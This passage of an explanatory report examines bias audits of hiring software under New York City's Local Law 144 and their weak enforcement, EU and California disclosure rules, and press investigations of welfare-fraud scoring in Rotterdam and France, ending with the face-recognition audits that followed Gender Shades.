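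Chance probably explains many of the low ratios. None of them came from comparing men with women, where the groups are usually largest. Gerchick and colleagues looked at each set of comparisons that contained a low ratio. In 41% of these sets, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate, and the other 59% had no clear pattern. Small groups tend to produce that kind of mixture. The low ratios also show that many employers did publish unflattering results.

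A high ratio isn't reassuring either, because 83% of the audits lacked data on race or sex for some applicants, and several lacked it for most. The missing data is why so many of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under the worst-case bounds described earlier.

About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. The rules allow this when there are too few real records, and their only requirement for the test data is an explanation of how the auditor obtained it. One audit used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores don't reflect how the tool treats applicants, so the audit could not show whether the tool was biased. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

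Pooling data made the reports harder to interpret. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and some of the results were identical. Gerchick and colleagues think the four companies' reports probably drew on the same analyses, and the law may well allow this. A job applicant at one of these companies couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from that company.

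In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. Some organisations posted their new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Companies advertised the results anyway. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when race or sex data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool failed on any point.

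### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that it was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department mostly waited for complaints. It received only two about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news article. One reason was the city's helpline, where 75% of test calls by the Comptroller's staff never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. But better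 call handling would solve only part of the problem, because a rejected applicant seldom knows whether software played a large enough part in the decision for the law to apply.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it made its decisions.

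The 17 are only possible violations, and one company may account for several. Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, so they provide no evidence about employers that published nothing, which may include the worst offenders.

The department replied to the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked the resources to do more. The first point is weak, because null compliance means that such evidence would rarely emerge unless the department looked for it. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. For example, it promised to check whether companies renew their audits each year and to ask for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all 17 possible violations.

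Timko and Schmidt report this reply in an account they wrote for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement. DCI produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, including every report with unexplained duplicate results.

Sources disagree about whether the department may look for violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to do so, but the Comptroller concluded that it could and rarely did. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to companies, reports that since the audit the department has gained more money and staff, a research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who enforced the law aggressively at the Federal Trade Commission. Automated decisions are among his early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens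 workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can subpoena companies. If that power extends to Local Law 144, the department could require an employer to say how much weight it gives a tool's scores, which outside researchers can't do. In May 2026, city council member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office within the department. The office would take complaints and recommend enforcement but could not impose penalties itself.

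### Who has the information and who pays the auditor

The law puts the duty to audit on employers, who usually lease their tools and know little about how they work. Stricter enforcement would not fix this weakness in its design. The vendor has the training data and the model, and Wright and colleagues report that employers and the auditors they hire typically have no direct access to either. The city has power over employers within its borders but not over vendors based elsewhere, and its guidance confirms that the vendor is not responsible for an audit.

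Gerchick and colleagues recount that auditors told other researchers they had serious trouble getting the data they needed. With records of applicants and scores, an auditor can still calculate the required ratios, but may be unable to trace a gap to a label or a proxy, or to test whether a different model would have narrowed it. The state bills that Fisher Phillips describes would shift some of the responsibility to vendors and developers by letting applicants sue them as well as employers.

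The rules on independence are reasonable but limited. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool. During the audit, it also can't work for the employer or vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. However, the city evidently doesn't count the audit fee as such an interest, since its guidance allows a vendor to arrange an independent audit of its own tool. An auditor doesn't need a licence or approval from the city. In a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the web page for the draft rules, one member of the public argued that AI auditing was becoming an industry that needed regulating too.

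Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, so payment alone doesn't make an audit worthless. But accountants need licences and follow detailed standards, whereas a bias auditor in New York can choose which period to cover, whether to pool employers and whether to leave out the impact ratios of very small groups. Suppose these choices give each auditor of a borderline tool a 50% chance of a clean result, meaning that every ratio is above 0.8. A company that hires up to three auditors in turn, stopping at the first clean result, has an 87.5% chance of getting one if the auditors' choices are independent. The law requires it to publish only the most recent audit, which will be the clean one. Nobody has shown how often this happens, and it can't be detected from the published audits alone.

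A company that knows how it will be tested can also behave differently under the test than it does the rest of the time.

### Repairing the audits

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws, several of which would add to what an audit must report. These are the most useful additions, with what the researchers found in the 116 audits or what the law now requires:

| Information | What it would let a reader check | Current position |
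|---|---|---|
| Name and version of the tool | Whether two audits tested the same software | No version number required |
| Date the employer first used it | Whether the audit came before the tool was in use | Required, but not found for 86% of audits |
| Type of job | Whether the auditor pooled different jobs | Not found for 62% |
| Sources of the data and how the auditor combined them | How far the results reflect this employer | Often impossible to tell |
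| Results at the cutoffs employers really use | Whether a gap appears above the median | Only the median required for scoring tools |
| Selection rate of people whose race or sex is unknown | How far the missing data could change the ratios | Not required |
| Auditor's access to the tool | What the auditor was able to test | Seldom reported |

They also propose a central register that keeps old audits, a standard format that software can read, and tests for bias by age, disability and pregnancy. Published guidelines would define when an auditor could pass a tool. Employers would have to register an audit before using a tool and name the people responsible for acting on the results.

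The law could also require companies to state who paid for the audit and list any other audits they commissioned in the same year, to discourage them from seeking out auditors who will favour them.

A register of audits would make the search easier but wouldn't end null compliance, because employers that consider themselves exempt would still be missing from it. The law would have to make them file something too, perhaps a short statement naming the tool and explaining why the law doesn't apply. Many employers would object to the paperwork, since nearly all large companies use some hiring software. But the city would then have a list to check, and it could punish an employer for a false statement more easily than for publishing nothing.

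The law could require an employer to explain any low impact ratio that is unlikely to be due to chance, and to look for a less discriminatory alternative. Requiring every ratio to be above 0.8 would work poorly. An audit with 23 ratios, some for very small groups, would often fail by chance even if the tool were fair. Companies would also have a stronger reason to pool their data or change auditors.

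Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that, since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI.

New York City may have to amend its law soon. The law takes its categories of race and sex from the report that large employers had to file with the EEOC each year, and the commission voted in December 2026 to end that requirement. The city's rules also model their calculations on federal guidelines that the EEOC has just rescinded. The city could avoid an argument about what the law requires by writing the categories into the law itself.

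### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of the duties on the vendor. It classes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits as "high-risk". For these systems, the vendor must examine the training data for possible biases, document how the system works and design it to keep logs. The deployer must monitor the system in use and keep the logs under its control. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the risks to people's rights before using the system.

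Employers can't avoid these duties by giving a score slightly less weight, as they can in New York. The Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions, but not those that profile individuals, which would include most software that scores job applicants.

The Act requires less outside scrutiny than New York's law. Vendors of hiring and credit systems check their own compliance, without an independent auditor, and the Act doesn't require anyone to publish selection rates or error rates by group. Regulators can demand the vendor's documents and, where necessary, its training data. The public has to rely on them to do so, and New York's experience suggests that whether they do depends heavily on an agency's staff and priorities.

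The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for systems like these until December 2027 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, it would be too early to judge how well they work.

### Published summaries of training data

The EU and California also require developers to disclose information about training data. Under the AI Act, companies that have released a new general-purpose AI model in the EU since August 2025 must publish a summary of the content they used to train it. In the Commission's template, developers list the large public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, and state whether they used licensed material, users' data or text generated by other models. They give the overall amount of data only in broad ranges.

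California's law, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI. Developers must disclose where their datasets came from, roughly how many items they contain, when the data was collected, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work. If the data is labeled, they must also describe the kinds of labels.

Researchers can use these summaries to decide what to examine. If a developer names a public dataset, anyone can download it and count who appears in it, as Girrbach and colleagues did with LAION-400M. From a list of websites, researchers might also learn that a model's training data included almost nothing from one region's newspapers.

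Nobody can measure the bias in training data from a list of its sources. Suppose two developers collect text from the same 1,000 websites, and one then applies a quality filter that removes most pages written in a minority dialect. Their lists would be identical, but their models might treat speakers of that dialect very differently. Ceron and colleagues had to sample documents from training data to measure its political leanings.

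The disclosure rules also don't cover the systems for which a short description would be most useful. The health algorithm disadvantaged Black patients because it predicted cost instead of illness, and outside experts would have known where to start if a published sentence had named cost as the training label. California's law requires developers to disclose training labels but covers only generative AI, and the EU's summaries cover only general-purpose models. Neither covers a model built only to score patients, borrowers or welfare recipients.

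## What journalists' investigations have changed

Reporters used freedom-of-information laws, not the disclosure rules in New York, California and the EU, to find out how Rotterdam and the CNAF scored welfare recipients. Legislators wrote the freedom-of-information laws with ordinary documents in mind. The Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It: Unlocking Europe's Welfare Fraud Algorithms* (2023), the reporters' account of the Rotterdam investigation, describes an appeal hearing at which the chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the machine-learning model as a PDF.

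### What reporters add to the statistics

Lighthouse Reports and its partners sent more than a hundred records requests in eight European countries. They usually began by asking an agency's press office whether the agency used machine learning to predict fraud, partly to see how cooperative it would be. If the agency seemed reluctant, they requested technical documents before code, so they would still have material for a story if it refused the rest. Agencies commonly objected that fraudsters could use a model file to avoid detection. The reporters answered that the most influential variable in Rotterdam's model was age, which nobody can change.

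Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and Vers Beton, a local magazine, used interviews to decide what to test, because the facts in Rotterdam's model can combine in far more ways than anyone could try. They visited community centres and welfare lawyers, and used what they heard to build the profiles they ran through the model. When single mothers with a migration background scored especially high in these tests, three reporters spent weeks sitting in on mothers' groups to find people willing to talk.

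Testimony can show how a wrong flag affects the person who gets it, which an error rate doesn't. Some people in Rotterdam temporarily lost their benefits. Others used European data protection law to request their own scores, and one man's file showed that his mental health problems had counted towards his score. In France, Le Monde's *Une mère isolée et précaire fragilisée par un contrôle ciblé* (2023) went through the scoring questions with a single mother and concluded that her score had put her near the top of her local office's pile of cases. But the agency had hidden most of the variable names in the model it was using by then, so the newspaper probably couldn't have reproduced her score exactly.

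The newsroom also published its methods and code. Academics reviewed the Rotterdam analysis before and after the reporters ran it, and the city had three weeks to respond. This openness lets critics test the findings, as Chouldechova did when she used ProPublica's data to test its claims about COMPAS.

Reporters can also check what companies say about audits they have paid for. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* reports that HireVue advertised a favourable audit of its hiring software and that three publications accused it of misrepresenting the result. The auditor had examined only one use of the product, a test for early-career candidates. HireVue replied that its press release had said so.

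### Before and after publication in the Netherlands

Rotterdam stopped using its model in 2021, two years before the story appeared, so the story can't have been the reason. The investigation did change what the city said about the model. A city alderman had told a broadcaster that there was no bias in the algorithm's input or output. After seeing the results, the city called them "pertinent, instructive and partly recognizable" and said other governments should know about the risks.

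Amsterdam ended its pilot in November 2023 because of its own results, long before the journalists published their findings. The journalists had asked for the records in January, so the officials knew during the pilot that outsiders were watching. That may have made the officials more cautious, but there is no evidence that it did.

The best Dutch example of press influence is the reporting on neighbourhood profiling. In 2022, Lighthouse Reports and its partners revealed that officials had singled out dozens of poor areas and profiled their residents by algorithm to find welfare fraud. Local newsrooms then spent a year on the subject, sent requests to 21 municipalities and published nearly 20 stories. In Kerkrade, one risk indicator was being a single mother on welfare whose child's father was unknown. Lighthouse Reports' *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals*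 (2024) reports that the government announced the previous November that it would halt all such neighbourhood projects.

The timing suggests that publicity helped stop the projects, because insiders had been warning about them for more than a decade without success. One data protection officer had told colleagues, "We will find fraud here because we have looked". This account comes from the newsroom itself, and a headline in its list of partners' stories describes the halt as temporary.

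### France after 2023

Le Monde and Lighthouse Reports published four articles on the CNAF's score in December 2023. In the model the agency used until 2020, families with a stable income averaged 0.33, while people who worked and received disability benefits averaged 0.66. Most people the agency flagged scored at least 0.6. Its director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed to Le Monde that the agency had never audited any of its models for bias.

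Stéphane Troussel, a local politician, used Le Monde's findings to refer the matter to the Défenseure des droits, France's rights ombudsman. More than 20 associations called on CNAF to stop using such algorithms. In October 2024, 15 organisations sued in the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, and by January 2026 there were 25, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

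Campaigners share the credit for this with the newspaper. La Quadrature du Net had published its own analysis of the code about a week before the articles, and it leads the lawsuit. According to a draft resolution in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, television and radio investigations in December 2022 stemmed from testimony that Changer de Cap had been collecting since 2021. Campaigners and reporters used each other's work, and nobody can say how much either would have achieved alone.

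EU law restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement, and the two sides in court disagree about whether the agency's score is such a decision. The agency argues that its staff decide whom to check, since they had not checked 37% of the households with scores of 0.9 or more within a year. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, a brief for the claimants, points out that the share checked rose from 28% for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63% for the highest scores, and argues that the score is therefore a decision in itself.

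The claimants need only present facts that suggest discrimination, and the agency must then justify its practice, although the agency disputes that this rule applies here. The brief quotes observations from October 2025 in which the ombudsman concluded that the agency had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination. The claimants also submitted a study by the agency's statisticians, and the agency then questioned the study's reliability.

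### A new model with much the same result

In January 2026 the agency introduced a new model and put the source code online for the first time. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) lists what the model's designers left out: nationality, gender, address, earlier checks, and behaviour such as logging in or contacting the agency. They kept income and the amounts people receive from various benefits.

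The agency gives reasons other than press coverage for replacing the model. Rules had changed, and since March 2025 recipients of two benefits had been getting pre-filled income forms, so a new model would have been needed anyway. But criticism probably affected its design, since the agency says it excluded the most "contestable" variables, and in minutes from June 2025 CNAF (2025) says it wants to allay fears about the score. The older model raised people's scores if their last email to the agency was three or four months old, and lowered them if it was more recent or older. It isn't clear when the agency dropped this rule, because it has not released the variables of the version in between.

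Leaving out sensitive variables made little difference to single parents. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a meeting of its ethics committee's working group, gives most of these figures. The first comes from Couturier, in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a member of parliament's written question to the government:

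| | Single-parent families' share |
|---|---|
| All recipient households | 16% |
| Households with long, large overpayments | 27% |
| Top 5% of scores, old model | 43% |
| Top 5% of scores, new model, before pre-filled forms | 43% |
| Top 5% of scores, new model, after pre-filled forms | 40% |

Single-parent families were 2.7 times as common among the old model's highest scores as among all households, and 1.6 times as common as among the overpayments the model is meant to find. Even the lower figure doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. About 31% of single-parent families have a long overpayment, against 18% of all households, and a ranking will concentrate a higher-risk group at the top even if each score is accurate. To find out whether the model is too harsh on single parents, the agency would have to compare how often checks find nothing for them and for other people with the same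 scores. The working group asked for data from real checks once the model was in use.

La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) argues that the new model repeats the old discrimination, and asks the court to end its use even if it finds the earlier version lawful. The claimants expected a public hearing in the spring of 2026. In April, a CNAF press pack still presented the model as the agency's tool for targeting checks.

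### Does naming a company change its product?

It is hard to know what any of these agencies would have done if nobody had published a story about them. The best comparative evidence on the effects of public naming comes from research on commercial software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested how well three companies' products could tell men from women in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. All three misclassified fewer than 1% of the lighter-skinned men but at least a fifth of the darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an auditor who worked on the follow-up, told The Markup that the study named the companies to start a public conversation.

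Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added two companies that the first study had not examined. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 22.5% |

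All three named companies improved a great deal in just over a year, and in 2018 each did better than Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named. This is stronger evidence than a reform that follows a news story, but weaker than an experiment. Nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name, and IBM did only modestly better than Kairos.

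Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software and that guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them. The second point makes the figures weaker evidence about police use of face recognition, but they are still evidence about the product the researchers tested. *Saving Face* (2020), a later paper by Raji, Gebru and colleagues, warned that companies may fix their products only for the tasks and groups an audit covers. The follow-up study could not rule this out because it used the same task and photographs as the original.

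IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier. But the finding that companies can fix a fault quickly when they have a reason still matters.

### The press as a substitute for a regulator

A newsroom can't force anyone to hand over records. Broussard (2023), a data journalist who has also worked with an audit firm, writes that outside investigators have no access to code or trade secrets, while state attorneys general can subpoena both. A newsroom also can't order a remedy. Couturier asked the French government how it would compensate the people affected by the score, but her question lapsed three months later when the parliament's term ended.

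Publicity sometimes helps an individual. Broussard describes a student whose graduate-school test scores were on hold, apparently because of a problem with the face-recognition check. After a colleague's posts about the case spread widely, the scores arrived just before her application deadline. The student worked for a research team that had written a report on face recognition in education, and the colleague pointed out that most students don't have that connection.

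Editors also need a story that readers will follow. Raji told The Markup that people can grasp bias in face recognition from the photographs, but that bias in interest rates is harder to relate to. The harm can still be large. Broussard cites a Berkeley study which found that Black and Latino borrowers paid almost a tenth of a percentage point more for their mortgages. On a $200,000 loan that comes to about $200 a year, which few borrowers would notice, but together these borrowers paid an extra $765 million a year.

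An investigation also describes only one version of a system. The French reporters could fully analyse only a model that the agency had retired three years earlier, and the agency has since replaced the model that followed it. Broussard points out that models decay as the world changes, which is a reason to repeat audits, but few newsrooms can spend another two years on the same algorithm.

Reporters and agencies can each measure a score's influence against the total that suits them. Lighthouse Reports wrote that a high score accounted for nearly seven in ten of the CNAF's most intrusive investigations, which can involve unannounced home visits. The agency reported in its 2026 press pack that the score accounts for less than 1% of its checks. Most of those 31.5 million checks were automatic comparisons of data. Of the 2.5 million that staff carried out, on paper or in person, the score accounted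 for 6.5%. These figures come from different years and can all be correct, but a reader who sees only one will get the wrong idea of how much the score matters.

### Do press findings start official inquiries?

The cases give mixed support to the argument, open to defenders of press scrutiny, that a newsroom doesn't need legal powers if its findings prompt someone who has them to act. France partly supports it, since Troussel relied on Le Monde when he went to the ombudsman. But the ombudsman's observations went to a court that was already hearing the campaigners' case, so the ombudsman might have made them without Troussel. The halt to the Dutch neighbourhood projects also supports the argument, but Rotterdam and Amsterdam don't, because both cities acted before the journalists published. In the American health algorithm case, New York's regulators were responding to an academic paper.

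These cases can't show how often an investigation leads to an inquiry, because the ones that changed nothing are easily forgotten.

Even when publicity starts an inquiry, officials may not be able to finish it. In Los Angeles, a campaign group's 2018 report on predictive policing led to public hearings and a review by the police department's inspector general. The group's founder told Broussard that the inspector general had found the software too complex to audit. Broussard thinks an audit was possible but the office probably didn't know how to do one. New York City's task force on automated decisions included experts, but the city wouldn't give them the data, and the task force disbanded after about a year.
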